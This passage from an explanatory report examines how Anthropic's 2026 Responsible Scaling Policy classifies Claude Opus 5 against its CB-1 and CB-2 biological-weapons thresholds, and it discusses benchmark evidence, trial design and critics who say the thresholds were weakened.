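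Mowshowitz said new biology tests were needed before Anthropic released another major model, and he doubted that the process would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

### Novel weapons under the 2026 policy

The 2026 versions of the RSP use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, which concerns novices and known weapons, is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

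Anthropic later ran two human trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. It used only automated tests for Opus 5 because it judged that the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model. It treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

Anthropic bases its CB-2 conclusion for Opus 5 on the argument that the model is weaker than Mythos 5, not on a human trial. Yet Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. One of those tests measured whether the models could match specialists by comparing them with 57 people who had done the same RNA design task. It did not measure how much people gained from using a model.

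Part of the evidence that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 comes from a small experiment in which models ran a harmless protein-design project by themselves. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 designs in one run and none in another, because it spent too long checking its own work. Anthropic regards this as important additional information, but there were only three runs, and the early version may have had faults that Anthropic later fixed. The argument also works only if Mythos 5 is below CB-2.

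The definition of CB-2 has also changed. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of a later model's system card, that the threshold used to cover significant help to threat actors in general, but since version 3.3 of the RSP has covered only a model that can substitute for scarce expertise. He calls this "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and another weakening of the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the RSP.

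A doubling of scores among PhDs in the creative biology trial might have qualified as significant help under the earlier wording, but under the current wording it would count only if Claude had given the team what a leading specialist could. Anthropic had set out to measure something close to this in the trial, so the new definition fits its evidence better. But the definition excludes another danger the trial might reveal, which is that a model could make many competent researchers faster without replacing the best one.

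### Where this leaves novices

Anthropic "conservatively" treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1. It says it does so because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models it already treated this way, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. It does not cite a trial with novices, and the classification does not show that Opus 5 can help a novice make a weapon.

The automated results are consistent with that judgment. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on the long-form virology tasks and 0.59 on the VCT, well above the expert average. Anthropic now calls a score above 0.80 on the virology tasks a benchmark of "notable capability", whereas in 2025 it treated such a score as ruling in ASL-3. These are still component tests, so they are weak evidence about novices.

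This approach is reasonable for choosing safeguards because Anthropic can apply them without waiting for a slow trial. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use with extra safeguards that block certain biology tasks. In *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, an Indian Express article on misuse by scientists, the company says it tightened its biology rules because newer models can handle far more complex scientific work.

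Outsiders can no longer track how much Claude helps novices. Anthropic says its protections make the risk from known weapons low but not negligible. The acquisition trial was designed to measure part of what a novice could do if those protections failed. In the ten-step example, even a modest rise above the Opus 4 group's average would make success much more likely, but Anthropic has not reported an acquisition trial that would show whether its later models have produced such a rise.
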